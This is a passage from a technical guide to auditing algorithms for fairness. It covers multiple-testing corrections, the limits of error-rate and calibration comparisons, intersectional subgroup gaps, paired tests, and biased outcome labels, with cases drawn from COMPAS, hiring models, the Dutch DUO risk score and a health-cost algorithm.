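If all 48 true ratios in the COMPAS audit were 1, tests at the 5% level would still produce 2.4 false alarms on average. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 91%. They aren't independent, because the same defendants appear in several of them, but the average is 2.4 either way.

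The strictest common remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of tests, so each of the 48 would need a p-value of about 0.001. This makes even one false alarm unlikely, but it also misses many real gaps. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is less severe. The auditor sorts the *m* p-values from smallest to largest, gives the one at rank *k* a limit of 0.05 × *k* / *m*, finds the highest rank at which the p-value is within its limit, and flags that comparison and all those ranked before it. With eight invented p-values:

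| Rank | p-value | Limit | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.00625 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.008 | 0.0125 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.012 | 0.01875 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.021 | 0.025 | Yes |
| 5 | 0.045 | 0.03125 | No |
| 6 to 8 | 0.20 or more | 0.0375 to 0.05 | No |

Without a correction, the auditor would flag five groups, and with Bonferroni only one. Benjamini-Hochberg flags four and keeps the expected share of false alarms among the flagged groups to 5% or less. Statisticians call that share the "false discovery rate", which is easy to confuse with the model's FDR. Both measure the share of flags that are wrong, but here the auditor is flagging groups.

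The correction can change the findings considerably. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) tested a hiring vendor's recommendations separately for each job, and counted adverse impact only where the ratio was below 0.8 and the difference was significant. The correction reduced the share of jobs counted as having adverse impact on Black applicants from 17.6% to 10.6%, and on Hispanic applicants from 6.1% to 0.8%. They add that the uncorrected figures may matter as much to a regulator, which can choose to investigate only the employers with suspicious results.

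Aequitas has no setting for either correction, but an auditor can apply both by hand to the unmasked p-values.

### Clearing groups as well as flagging them

In *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, Cherian and Candès (2023) distinguish between flagging groups that a model treats badly and certifying that it performs adequately for a group. A false certificate is the worse mistake because it hides a real problem. They therefore use the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure for flags but set a stricter standard for certificates, which must all be correct at once with, say, 95% probability.

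The certificates rely on the bootstrap, which estimates chance variation by resampling the data. The computer draws a new dataset of the same size from the original rows, with replacement, so some people appear more than once and others not at all. It then recalculates every group's gap and records the largest error. After several hundred repetitions, the 95th percentile of these largest errors gives a margin of error that covers all the groups at once. Small groups vary much more than large ones and would usually produce the largest error, so Cherian and Candès rescale each group's error first. Without this step, the bounds were too wide to be useful except for the largest groups.

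They tried both methods on 6,781 COMPAS defendants, covering every combination of race, sex and age band (the paper gives both 48 and 58 as the number of groups). They flagged groups whose FPR was more than 5 percentage points above the average, while limiting the expected share of mistaken flags to 10%. Among Black defendants, the flagged groups were the younger ones, and nearly every group of people under 25 was flagged. Age evidently accounts for a good deal of who gets a false positive, which a comparison by race alone would not reveal.

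The researchers could certify with 90% confidence that Black defendants flagged by COMPAS were at least 1.87 percentage points more likely to be re-arrested than flagged white defendants. This is a difference in precision, Northpointe's preferred measure, and a stronger statement than Northpointe's finding of no significant difference. But the researchers also identified women, women under 25 and white women under 25 as having precision at least 5 points below the average, so COMPAS doesn't meet Northpointe's standard for every group.

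These guarantees are exact only in large samples. In one simulation where false certificates should have appeared in at most 10% of audits, they appeared in 14.5% of audits with 100 rows and 9.5% of audits with 1,600. In another, the method certified 14.5% of the groups that should have been certified with 100 rows, compared with 71% with 1,600. A group that doesn't get a certificate may therefore still be well served.

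Some newer work aims for more precise estimates from the same data. Outcomes are often slow or expensive to collect, and *Targeted Learning for Inference on Data Fairness* (2025) describes a method by Gao and Gronsbell that predicts the missing outcomes, then corrects the predictions using people whose outcomes are known. Other researchers use Bayesian models to make estimates for small groups more stable. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) accepts that these estimates may be better than the raw rates, but argues for confidence intervals because they support clearer statistical and ethical judgements. It also warns that estimates for extremely small groups remain uncertain.

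Cherian and Candès provide a Python package, fairaudit, for auditors who don't want to program the methods themselves. EquiBoots, a newer toolkit still in an early release, combines bootstrap intervals with significance tests, corrections for multiple testing and a check on group size.

### How an accurate score can produce unequal errors

Suppose the gap is large and certain. It still may not mean that the score is wrong about anybody. Imagine two groups of 100 defendants and a score that gives each person's true risk of re-arrest. In group A, 50 people have a risk of 20% and 50 have a risk of 60%. In group B, 80 people have the lower risk and 20 the higher one. The court flags everyone at 60%, whatever their group. On average, the results are:

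| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 40 / 100 = 40% | 28 / 100 = 28% |
| FPR | 20 / 60 = 33% | 8 / 72 = 11% |
| FNR | 10 / 40 = 25% | 16 / 28 = 57% |
| FDR | 20 / 50 = 40% | 8 / 20 = 40% |
| FOR | 10 / 50 = 20% | 16 / 80 = 20% |

Group A's false positive rate is three times group B's, even though the score is as accurate as it could be and the court treats people with equal risk the same way. A larger share of group A is at high risk, so a larger share of its members who stay out of trouble had scores above the threshold.

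An error rate averages over everyone on one side of the threshold, including people far from it, but unequal treatment would show up at the margin, among people whom the court only just flags or only just releases. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) call this the problem of infra-marginality in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*.

The problem can arise even when base rates are equal. A third group in which all 100 people had a risk of 40% would have the same base rate as group A, but the court would flag none of them, so the group's FPR would be zero. The FDR has the same problem. If the high-risk half of group A had a risk of 80% instead of 60% and the threshold stayed the same, group A's FDR would fall to 20%, against 40% in group B. Corbett-Davies and Goel therefore reject all measures computed from the four cells as tests of discrimination, including the ones that Northpointe preferred.

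They recommend a single threshold based on costs and benefits. If detaining someone costs *c*, and preventing a crime is worth *b*, then detaining a person with risk *r* is worthwhile when *r* × *b* is at least *c*, or

*r* ≥ *c* / *b*.

If preventing a crime does twice as much good as a detention does harm, the threshold is 50% for everybody. Equalising the FPRs would mean abandoning this rule. To lower group A's FPR to 11%, the court would have to release about 33 people in group A at 60% risk while detaining everyone in group B at the same risk. To raise group B's FPR to 33%, it would have to detain 20 people in group B at 20% risk while releasing all 50 people in group A at that risk.

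The argument depends on errors being equally harmful for everyone, which Corbett-Davies and Goel concede may not be true. If detaining Black defendants does more social harm than detaining white defendants, that could justify different thresholds. A bank might also set different lending standards for different groups to improve the long-run distribution of wealth.

### Why calibration isn't enough

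The defence also assumes that the score is accurate, and the usual evidence for this is calibration (a score of 0.4 means a 40% risk in every group). But a score can be calibrated and still leave out information that would help some people.

In the example of the two groups, if the developer omits whatever distinguishes the low-risk from the high-risk members of group A, the score can do no better than give all 100 of them 0.4. The score is still calibrated, because 40% of them will be re-arrested and group B keeps its scores of 0.2 and 0.6. If the court flags everyone at 0.4 or above, it flags all of group A, including 50 people whose real risk is 20%. With the missing information, the court would not have flagged those 50 at the same threshold.

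Corbett-Davies and Goel give the example of redlining, the illegal practice of refusing loans by neighbourhood. A bank that wanted to avoid minority applicants could score them by neighbourhood alone and ignore their incomes and credit histories. If minority and majority applicants in each neighbourhood default at similar rates, the score is calibrated, but the bank can still turn away creditworthy people because of where they live. A careless developer could build such a score by accident. The score would pass a calibration check in either case, so an auditor also needs to know which facts the model used and whether other recorded facts would have distinguished between people with the same score.

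COMPAS has the same FPR for men and women, 32%, but its score overstates women's risk. When Corbett-Davies and Goel compared re-arrests at each score, fewer than 50% of women with a score of 7 had been re-arrested, compared with more than 60% of men. Women with a 7 were about as risky as men with a 5. An accurate score would probably have given women a lower FPR than men, and the overstatement raised it to the same level. Because of this problem, some jurisdictions, including Wisconsin, use separate risk tools for men and women.

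### Unequal errors as a harm in themselves

Critics can accept the arithmetic and still object to the gap. In the first version of the example, a member of group A who will stay out of trouble has a one-in-three chance of being flagged, compared with one in nine for a similar member of group B. Different risk distributions may explain that gap, but the explanation doesn't reduce the time anyone spends in jail. The Aequitas walk-through takes this view of COMPAS. It treats the score as calibrated but still calls the difference in false positives between Black and white defendants "unfair".

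Both positions are sound. An FPR gap is good evidence that mistakes fall more heavily on one group, but weak evidence that the score is defective. To find out whether the score is defective, an auditor has to look at calibration and at what the model leaves out. Making a flag less harmful would reduce the burden of those mistakes without changing the threshold for either group. By Chouldechova's formula, if a COMPAS flag added 10 days in jail instead of 100, the average difference in added jail time between Black and white defendants with no new arrest would fall from 21 days to 2.

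Better information would also reduce the burden. Suppose an interview could show that, in both groups, three-fifths of the people at 60% risk have a risk of 90% and the other two-fifths have a risk of 15%. The court would then flag only those at 90%. It would miss a few more people who go on to be re-arrested, but false flags in group A would fall from 20 to 3 and the FPRs would drop to 5% and 1.7%. The disparity would still be 3, so Aequitas would report no improvement.

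## Gaps that group averages hide

Every rate in an Aequitas report is an average over a whole group. A model can therefore pass an audit for both Black people and women while treating some Black people, or some women, much worse than others.

### When pooling jobs hides adverse impact

The largest field case is the hiring study by Bommasani and colleagues, discussed earlier as an example of correcting for multiple tests. They obtained records of 4,197,168 applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022. All the employers screened applicants with models from pymetrics, a company that uses online games to measure traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current employees in the role from random people in the pymetrics database. The model recommended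 applicants who scored above 0.5. Bommasani and colleagues treat the others as rejected, because a typical position drew about 2,400 applications, too many to review by hand.

Taken together, the recommendations pass the four-fifths rule. The models recommended 52.5% of applications from Black applicants and 58.3% of those from White applicants, a ratio of 0.90. Researchers at pymetrics had earlier pooled the data in the same way and found nothing that would call for scrutiny. But the US guidelines apply to each job separately, so Bommasani and colleagues repeated the calculation for each position:

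| | Black | Asian | Hispanic | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate, all positions pooled | 52.5% | 53.3% | 56.8% | 58.3% |
| Ratio to the White rate | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.97 | 1 |
| Positions with adverse impact on the group | 82 of 772 (10.6%) | 47 of 883 (5.3%) | 6 of 748 (0.8%) | 4 of 877 (0.5%) |
| Share of the group's applications that went to those positions | 25.9% | 14.7% | 1.6% | 0.8% |

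The pooled ratio passes because it combines the positions that show adverse impact with a larger number that don't. In the 82 positions with adverse impact on Black applicants, the models would have recommended 11,513 more applications from Black applicants if they had selected them at the same rate as those from the most-selected racial group. Those positions received 39,986 applications from Black applicants, so the shortfall was 29 percentage points. Across all of the roughly 154,600 applications from Black applicants, the same 11,513 applications amount to a shortfall of about 7 points.

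Pooling by occupation hides the problem almost as much. In business and financial operations, the ratio for Black applicants was 0.83, which passes, although 16 of the 115 positions tested had adverse impact on them. Bommasani and colleagues compare this to an algorithm that recommends only men as doctors and only women as nurses but could still select men and women at equal rates overall.

#### How they tested each position

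Adverse impact required both a ratio below 0.8 and a significant gap. To test significance, the researchers divided the gap between the two selection rates by its standard error:

z = (s₁ − s₂) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)],

where s₁ and s₂ are the selection rates of the most-selected group and the group in question, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants, and p is the selection rate of the two groups combined. They required a z of at least 1.96 before correcting for the number of tests.

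Positions with few applicants rarely meet this standard. If a model recommends 120 of 200 White applicants and 13 of 30 Black applicants, the ratio of recommendation rates is 0.72, but z is only 1.7, so the position doesn't count.

#### What the hiring data leave out

About 60% of applicants have no race on record, partly because each employer decided whether pymetrics could ask. Bommasani and colleagues didn't test positions with fewer than 30 applicants who had stated their race, and more than half of the 1,746 positions have no result for Black applicants. The researchers expect they underestimated the harm, since they couldn't count affected people who didn't state their race or positions they couldn't test. That is reasonable for the number of people affected, but the percentages could be too high or too low, because employers that allowed the question may differ from those that didn't.

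The study also covers only selection rates. The researchers had no data on job performance, so they could not calculate error rates or tell whether the recommended applicants were better suited to the job. They also did not know how hiring managers used the recommendations, or whether another model would have worked equally well for the employers with a smaller gap, which matters in a US discrimination case. A vendor that screens résumés instead of game results might have quite different gaps.

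Even with these limits, the pooled figure does not describe any single job or model. An auditor with data from several jobs, clinics or branches should run Aequitas on each one separately. Adding the job as another group column would not do the same thing, because Aequitas would then compare selection rates between jobs. The official example for New York City's audit law appears to merge the data, so an audit that follows it could miss what Bommasani and colleagues found.

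### Fair by race and by sex, but not by both

Averages can also hide a gap within a single job. Suppose that 400 people apply, 100 from each combination of race and sex, and a model selects 180 of them:

| | Men | Women | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black applicants | 60 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 90 of 200 (45%) |
| White applicants | 30 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 90 of 200 (45%) |
| Both races | 90 of 200 (45%) | 90 of 200 (45%) | 180 of 400 (45%) |

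Aequitas would report a selection-rate disparity of exactly 1 for race and for sex, even though the model selects Black women half as often as White women and White men half as often as Black men.

Aequitas audits each group column separately, so it detects this gap only if the auditor builds a column for the combination:

```python
df["race_sex"] = df["race"] + ", " + df["sex"]
```

With version 1.0, the auditor should do this while both columns still hold plain text, then convert the new column to the categorical type. With White women as the reference group, the disparity for Black women is 0.5.

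*Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) names the problem after the practice of drawing electoral districts to favour one party. Its example is a model that selects every Black man and every White woman and nobody else. The model selects half of each race and half of each sex, but no Black women. If outcomes are random, its error rates are also equal across races and across sexes.

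This can happen without the developer intending it. Kearns and colleagues found similar gaps after applying standard machine-learning methods to real data. According to *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), their 2019 follow-up found that common methods for correcting bias often equalised the specified groups but left substantial gaps in combinations of those groups. An auditor should therefore check combinations, especially when the developer has already corrected the model for race and sex separately.

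#### Race and sex together in the hiring data

Bommasani and colleagues also repeated their position-by-position test for combinations of race and sex. Across all positions, the models recommended Black women more often than Black men (53.0% vs. 52.0%). But 43.8% of Black women's applications went to positions with adverse impact on Black women, compared with 35.4% for Black men.

Both shares are well above the 25.9% for Black applicants as a whole, but some of the increase comes from the test itself, not from disparities that the simpler analysis missed. The test compares each group with the most-selected group for the position, and the highest of many rates is usually higher than the highest of a few, partly by chance. Bommasani and colleagues conclude more cautiously that the disparities for each race are similar for men and women.

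### Searching through many subgroups

The COMPAS file has eleven groups when an auditor looks at race, sex and age separately, and up to 83 when the auditor adds every pair and every combination of all three. A computer can test 83 groups in a moment, but some contain very few defendants. The 18 Native American defendants, for example, are spread over six combinations of sex and age.

As noted earlier, an auditor needs about 820 people with a negative outcome in each group for a good chance of detecting a disparity of 1.25 in the false positive rate (FPR). COMPAS has 36 combinations of race, sex and age band, so an audit of all of them would need about 29,500 such people, even if they were spread evenly. The file has only 3,963 people with a negative outcome. In the hiring data, too, Bommasani and colleagues could test fewer positions for the narrower group: 772 for Black applicants but only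 about 660 for Black women.

#### Weighting a gap by the size of the group

Kearns and colleagues deal with small groups by multiplying each gap by the group's size. For the FPR, their measure is

(share of all people who are in the group and had a negative outcome) × |group's FPR − overall FPR|.

The test multiplies the share of all defendants who belong to a group and have no new arrest by the difference between that group's false positive rate and the overall rate. A model passes if this product is below a chosen limit for every group. In the COMPAS file, Black defendants with no new arrest make up 24.9% of all defendants, and their false positive rate is 12.5 percentage points above the overall rate, so the product is 0.031.

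Multiplying each gap by the group's share of the data makes the statistics manageable. Each extra yes-or-no attribute doubles the number of full combinations, but the amount of data needed to estimate all the products grows only in proportion to the number of attributes. However, the weighting can hide large gaps in small groups. If a group consisted of 18 defendants with no new arrest and COMPAS flagged them all, its FPR would be 100%, but the product would be only 0.0017, one-eighteenth of the figure for Black defendants. A limit strict enough to catch this gap would also catch trivial gaps in large groups. An auditor who uses this measure should therefore also publish the unweighted gaps and the group sizes.

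An auditor also cannot demand equal rates for every possible group, because any model that makes mistakes is unfair to the group of people it misjudged. Kearns and colleagues avoid this problem by considering only groups that a reasonably simple rule can define from protected attributes, such as "women over 45".

#### Why the search is hard

Eighteen yes-or-no attributes produce 262,144 full combinations, and 40 produce more than a trillion. Kearns and colleagues prove that, under standard assumptions in computer science, any method guaranteed to find a substantial gap whenever one exists will take impractically long on some datasets.

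The proof also suggests a practical method, because it shows that finding an unfairly treated group is equivalent to predicting the model's decisions from protected attributes alone. In the example with 400 applicants, someone who guessed that the model rejected everybody would be right 55% of the time. Knowing only an applicant's race or only their sex wouldn't improve the guess. But someone who guessed that the model selected Black men and White women and rejected everyone else would be right for 260 of the 400, or 65%, and that improvement reveals the gap. An auditor can therefore train an ordinary predictive model on the protected attributes and check whether it beats always guessing the most common decision. To look for gaps in the FPR, the auditor does the same with only the people whose outcome was negative.

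The result depends on the kind of model the auditor trains. A linear regression that adds up separate effects of race and sex would show no gap in this example, because neither has any effect by itself, unless the auditor added their combination as a variable. Finding no gap is therefore much weaker evidence than finding a large one.

Kearns and colleagues used linear regression for the search in their experiment. They predicted which of 1,994 US communities were in the top 30% for violent crime, and searched for unfairly treated groups defined by 18 attributes, mostly related to race. Their training method alternates between finding the group with the largest weighted gap and retraining the model with a penalty for that gap. The most accurate of the resulting models had an error rate of about 12% and a largest weighted gap of 0.025. The least accurate had an error rate of 21%, and the search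 found no gap in its predictions. Predicting "low crime" everywhere would have been wrong 30% of the time. They measured these results on the training data, so the results don't show how well the models would do on other communities.

### Looking for groups without a list

All these searches need data on protected attributes, which the organisation may not have. The Dutch non-profit Algorithm Audit has built a tool that instead groups people by other characteristics and looks for clusters that a model treats differently. In *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*, Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025) tried it on a case where other evidence had already established discrimination.

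From 2012 to 2023, the Dutch education agency DUO used a risk score to help choose which students to investigate for falsely claiming a grant for students living away from their parents. The score came from a simple formula based on the type of education, the student's age and the distance to the parents' address. A 17-year-old in the lower levels of vocational education who lived 500 metres from their parents scored 120. A 19-year-old university student who lived 30 kilometres away scored 20. DUO counted anyone who scored 60 or more as high risk.

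The formula didn't use migration background, but students with a non-European background were more likely to be in vocational education and to live near their parents. In 2024 the Dutch government apologised for indirect discrimination and announced 61 million euros in compensation.

#### How the clustering works

The tool starts with all the students in one cluster. At each step, it splits the cluster in which the chosen measure varies most into two, grouping students with similar characteristics together. Here the measure was whether DUO had classified the student as high risk. The tool keeps a split only if both new clusters are large enough, and stops when no acceptable split remains.

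Holstege and colleagues formed the clusters on 80% of the data and tested the differences between them on the remaining 20%. The tool chooses clusters partly for their differences, so testing on the same data would exaggerate those differences. In simulations with no true differences, the clusters still differed substantially in the data used to form them, but not in new data. The researchers also had to correct for testing several clusters, because the false alarm rate otherwise exceeded the intended 5%.

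For 214,599 students in 2014, the tool found three clusters:

| | Students | High risk | Estimated share with a non-European background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster 1: all at university, mostly far from their parents | 56,354 | 3% | 10% |
| Cluster 2: more often in higher professional education | 123,203 | 19% | 17% |
| Cluster 3: more often in vocational education and near their parents | 35,042 | 50% | 41% |

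The last column comes from Statistics Netherlands, which gave the researchers the share of students with a non-European background for each combination of education, age and distance. The tool did not use this information. In the 2019 data, it found one cluster with 17% of students at high risk and an estimated 14% with a non-European background, and another with 46% at high risk and an estimated 36% with a non-European background.

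#### What the clusters don't establish

The tool built its clusters from the same three characteristics that DUO's formula used. Large differences in risk classification were therefore almost inevitable, and would have appeared even if the formula had affected students of every background equally. The figures from Statistics Netherlands connect the clusters to discrimination. Without them, an auditor would know only that DUO classified vocational students who lived near home as high risk more often, which anyone could learn by reading the formula. The tool is more useful for a complex model whose rules nobody can read.

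The gap between clusters is also much larger than the gap between students of different backgrounds. If DUO had classified students of both backgrounds as high risk equally often within each cluster, about 28% of students with a non-European background and 18% of the others would have been high risk, a disparity of about 1.5. The true disparity may be larger, because background and risk score could also be related within clusters, but it is far below the ratio of 17 between clusters 3 and 1.

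Holstege and colleagues compared selection rates rather than error rates because DUO had manually reviewed only 3,179 of the students in their data. The clusters therefore can't show whether the high-risk students were more likely to be breaking the rules. Even an established gap wouldn't prove unlawful discrimination, since EU law allows indirect discrimination that is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. The researchers present the tool as a starting point for human experts.

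Clustering can also miss small groups. For the 2014 data, the researchers considered minimum cluster sizes from 5,000 to 30,000 students. If DUO's formula had treated a few hundred students particularly badly, they would have ended up in a much larger cluster, and its average would have hidden them.

### Paired tests

In a paired test, the auditor changes only the person's group in a case and compares the two decisions, which avoids averaging over different people. An unrelated testing tool, also called Aequitas, uses this method. Economists have long tested human employers this way, with matched résumés that differ in whether the applicant's name sounds Black or white. With software, the auditor can submit both versions of exactly the same case.

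In *Disparity Laundering*, Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) ran paired tests on teams of language models that decide how urgently to treat emergency patients. They took 120 real cases from a US hospital database and wrote versions that differed by one word, changing "a 47-year-old male" to "a 47-year-old Black male" or "a 47-year-old White male". Each team had five copies of one model. The copies first answered separately, then read some of the others' answers and revised their own over two rounds. A final step combined the five answers into one decision. The researchers tested five models and four arrangements of which copies could read each other's answers, and ran each combination three times.

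The teams rated urgency from 1 (resuscitation) to 5 (non-urgent). In all 20 combinations of model and arrangement, they rated the Black version as more urgent on average, by 0.019 to 0.069 of a level. With gaps this small, most pairs received the same rating. In one combination, the team rated the Black version as more urgent in 23 of 360 pairs, the White version as more urgent in 6, and both versions the same in the other 331.

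The models' answers vary somewhat from run to run, so some of those 29 differences would have occurred even without a change of race, but chance alone should have divided them about evenly. Wang and colleagues give no confidence intervals, and the same 120 patients appear in every combination, so the exact size of each gap is uncertain. The direction is more convincing, because the Black version received more urgent care in 57 of 60 runs and the other three showed no gap. More urgent care can also cause harm. Emergency departments have limited staff, so a patient rated as too urgent can delay somebody else's treatment or receive unnecessary tests.

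An audit of accuracy would have missed this gap. In the 60 cases where the researchers compared the teams' ratings with the hospital's, each model's average error differed by at most 0.034 of a level between the Black and White versions. Comparing the average urgency of real Black and White patients wouldn't have isolated the gap either, because those patients arrive with different illnesses. A paired test holds the illness constant, so it can detect a small effect with only 120 patients.

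Reading the models' explanations wouldn't have revealed the gap. The researchers asked for written reasons in another 720 paired runs. The two versions received different ratings in 62 pairs, and none of the 1,983 explanations behind those ratings mentioned race. Hiding race from the final step didn't remove the gap, because the five earlier answers already reflected race. Giving every copy the version without race removed the gap by construction, with little change in accuracy.

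#### Testing one model or the whole team

Wang and colleagues argue that testing each model separately cannot certify a team. Their results on race support only the narrower claim that such tests don't give the size of a team's gap. The models' separate first answers already favoured the Black version in all 20 combinations, so a paired test of one model would have revealed the direction. But when each copy could read only the one before it, the gap grew from 0.033 to 0.064 for the model Qwen3 and shrank from 0.086 to 0.053 for Mistral.

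Their evidence on sex is weaker. With one model and one arrangement, the copies began to favour scans for male patients during the discussion. The researchers base this on ten cases in which the gap changed, and the preference had disappeared by the final decision, so no patient would have received different treatment. All these systems were research prototypes, and the study doesn't show how often hospitals use such teams or how a deployed one would behave. Still, it is a good reason to run the paired test on the complete system that issues the decision.

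### What paired tests miss

DUO's formula would have passed a paired test on migration background, because it didn't use that information. The harm came through education and distance, which stay the same in both versions of a case.

Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, tries to detect some of these indirect effects as well. The auditor divides a candidate's characteristics into merit, such as education, and protected attributes with their close proxies. The method then changes everything on the second list to the values of the advantaged group and scores the candidate again:

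shift = original score − score after the change.

If a candidate scored 55 and would have scored 63 after the change, the shift is −8. With a threshold of 60, the change would turn a rejection into a selection, so the method flags that decision for review.

This gives a reviewer specific decisions to examine, which a group disparity can't. Barach tested it on US census records, treating a high income as equivalent to passing a hiring screen. Reviewing the method's top-ranked 5% of decisions would have uncovered 55% of the rejections that the change reversed, compared with 6% when the ranking used only group membership. But the comparison is partly circular, because Barach defines a biased decision as one that the same change reverses. It doesn't show that the method would find decisions that a court or an independent expert considered discriminatory.

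Correcting the flagged decisions raised the selection-rate ratio substantially but not to the legal standard. Some of the characteristics that Barach counted as merit were related to the protected groups, and the method leaves merit unchanged. The method also misses any proxy that is not on the auditor's list.

Some cases can't be paired by changing only the patient's sex. Wang and colleagues tested sex only on 118 cases in which it shouldn't affect treatment, because changing the sex of a pregnant patient would produce an impossible case. A paired test therefore can't show whether a model handles conditions specific to women as well as it handles others, and an auditor needs real outcomes to check that.

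Sorting features into merit and proxy also takes judgement. Barach counts weekly working hours as merit, but someone else might call them a proxy because they partly reflect who looks after children. The same candidate could then get a different shift from the same model, so an auditor who uses this method should publish the lists of merit and proxy features with the results.

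## Outcomes that are mismeasured, missing or changed by the decision

Paired tests work without outcomes, but error rates don't, and an error rate is only as good as the outcome labels behind it. Labels can go wrong in three ways. They may record something other than what the organisation cares about, they may be missing for most people, or the organisation's own action may have changed them. Each fault spoils different rates:

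| Fault in the outcome label | Rates it spoils | Rates it leaves intact |
|---|---|---|
| It records the wrong thing | All four error rates | Selection rate |
| It exists only for flagged people | FPR, FNR, FOR | Selection rate, FDR |
| Help has changed it for flagged people | FPR, FNR, FDR | Selection rate, FOR |

### A health algorithm that predicted cost

Many US health systems offer extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments, to patients with complex needs, and use commercial risk scores to find them. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people a year. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied one such score at a large academic hospital, using its inputs, its predictions and the later health records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients. The hospital automatically identified patients for the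 programme if their score was above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for White patients. The score didn't use race. The gap arose because the developer had trained the score to predict each patient's costs the following year, as a stand-in for how much care they would need. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less a year, so an accurate prediction of cost understated their needs.

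To see how this affected selection, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally sick. The Black share of those selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. A real model could hardly match this, because the simulation used patients' actual health in the year the score was meant to predict. When the researchers trained new models, the Black share of the highest-risk group was 14.1% for the model trained to predict cost and 26.7% for the one trained to predict active chronic conditions. Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026), in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, confuse the two results when they give 46.5% as the effect of replacing cost with a closer measure of need.

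#### Why an audit against cost would have passed

An auditor who used cost as the outcome would have found little wrong, because the score was about equally well calibrated on cost for both races. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients cost $35,541 and White patients $34,059. With "high cost" as a yes-or-no outcome, the false discovery rates (FDRs) would probably have been similar too. The false positive and false negative rates (FPR and FNR) might still have differed, but the researchers report neither.

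An auditor could easily have concluded, wrongly, from the selection rates that the score favoured Black patients. Black patients made up about 12% of the sample but 17.7% of those above the cutoff, so their selection rate was about 1.6 times that of White patients. In the simulation without the bias, the ratio would have been about 6.4.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. It then worked with the researchers to replace the model's target with one that combined health and cost, which reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

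### When one group's outcomes go unrecorded

A label can also target the right outcome but miss more cases in one group than in another. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) notes that barriers to care leave illnesses undiagnosed, and that police who concentrate on poorer neighbourhoods record more of the offences there.

Suppose a model predicts which patients have diabetes. Groups A and B each have 100 patients, 40 of whom have the disease. In both groups, the model flags 30 of those 40, along with 12 of the 60 healthy patients. Doctors have diagnosed everyone in group A who has diabetes but only half of those in group B, whether or not the model flagged them. The records for group B therefore show only 20 positive outcomes, and the model flagged 15 of them:

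| Rate | True rate, both groups | Measured rate, group B | Measured disparity, B to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| FPR | 12 / 60 = 20% | 27 / 80 = 33.8% | 1.69 |
| FNR | 10 / 40 = 25% | 5 / 20 = 25% | 1 |
| FDR | 12 / 42 = 28.6% | 27 / 42 = 64.3% | 2.25 |
| FOR | 10 / 58 = 17.2% | 5 / 58 = 8.6% | 0.5 |

Aequitas would fail the model on three of the four rates, although the model performs identically in both groups. The measured FNR is correct only because the missing diagnoses are unrelated to the model's flags. If the 20 undiagnosed patients had included all ten whom the model missed, the measured FNR for group B would have been zero.

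#### COMPAS and unrecorded offences

The outcome in the COMPAS data is re-arrest, which isn't the same as re-offending. Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020), in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, cite surveys in which white Americans were at least as likely as Black Americans to use or sell drugs, although Black Americans were more than twice as likely to be arrested for it. For violent crime, the limited evidence suggests that differences in policing matter much less.

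Fogliato and his co-authors asked how unrecorded offences could change ProPublica's findings. To keep the calculation simple, they assumed that every arrest followed a real offence and that only white defendants had offences missing from the records. Suppose white defendants had really re-offended as often as Black defendants were re-arrested. By ProPublica's counts, about 296 of the white defendants with no new arrest would then be hidden re-offenders. Nobody knows which ones, but the counts still limit what the true rates could be. The FPR is lowest if COMPAS flagged all 296, which gives (349 − 296) / (1,488 − 296), and highest if it flagged none of them, which gives 349 / (1,488 − 296). The same reasoning works for the other rates:

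| Rate | White defendants, as recorded | White defendants, with 296 hidden re-offenders | Black defendants, as recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| FPR | 23.5% | 4.4% to 29.3% | 44.8% |
| FNR | 47.7% | 36.5% to 60.0% | 28.0% |
| FDR | 40.9% | 6.2% to 40.9% | 37.0% |

The gaps in the false positive and false negative rates would have remained even if both groups had re-offended equally often. This weakens the argument that the gaps ProPublica found result only from different base rates.

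Northpointe's defence is less robust. If COMPAS had flagged the hidden re-offenders as often as the recorded ones, the FDR for white defendants would have been about 23%. The disparity for Black defendants would then have been 1.6 instead of 0.91, and COMPAS would have failed the test that Northpointe preferred. Calibration is even less robust. Fogliato and colleagues found that 20 hidden white re-offenders could make the score fail a standard calibration test if they all had a score of 8. It would take about 30 if they were spread more evenly across the scores.

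Unrecorded offences could also account for an apparent bias. In Pennsylvania sentencing data, a score that the researchers built seemed to overstate white offenders' risk of re-offending. But the score could have been calibrated if about 7% of the white re-offenders had escaped arrest.

### A child-welfare model that predicted separations

Convenient targets are still common. *Open Veins of AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, 2026) reviews a decade of work in the Global South by Eticas, an auditing organisation. One of the four recurring problems it lists is that targets are chosen because they are predictable. The clearest example is a model in an unnamed Latin American country that scores 3.9 million children and suggests alerts for the 5% with the highest estimated risk.

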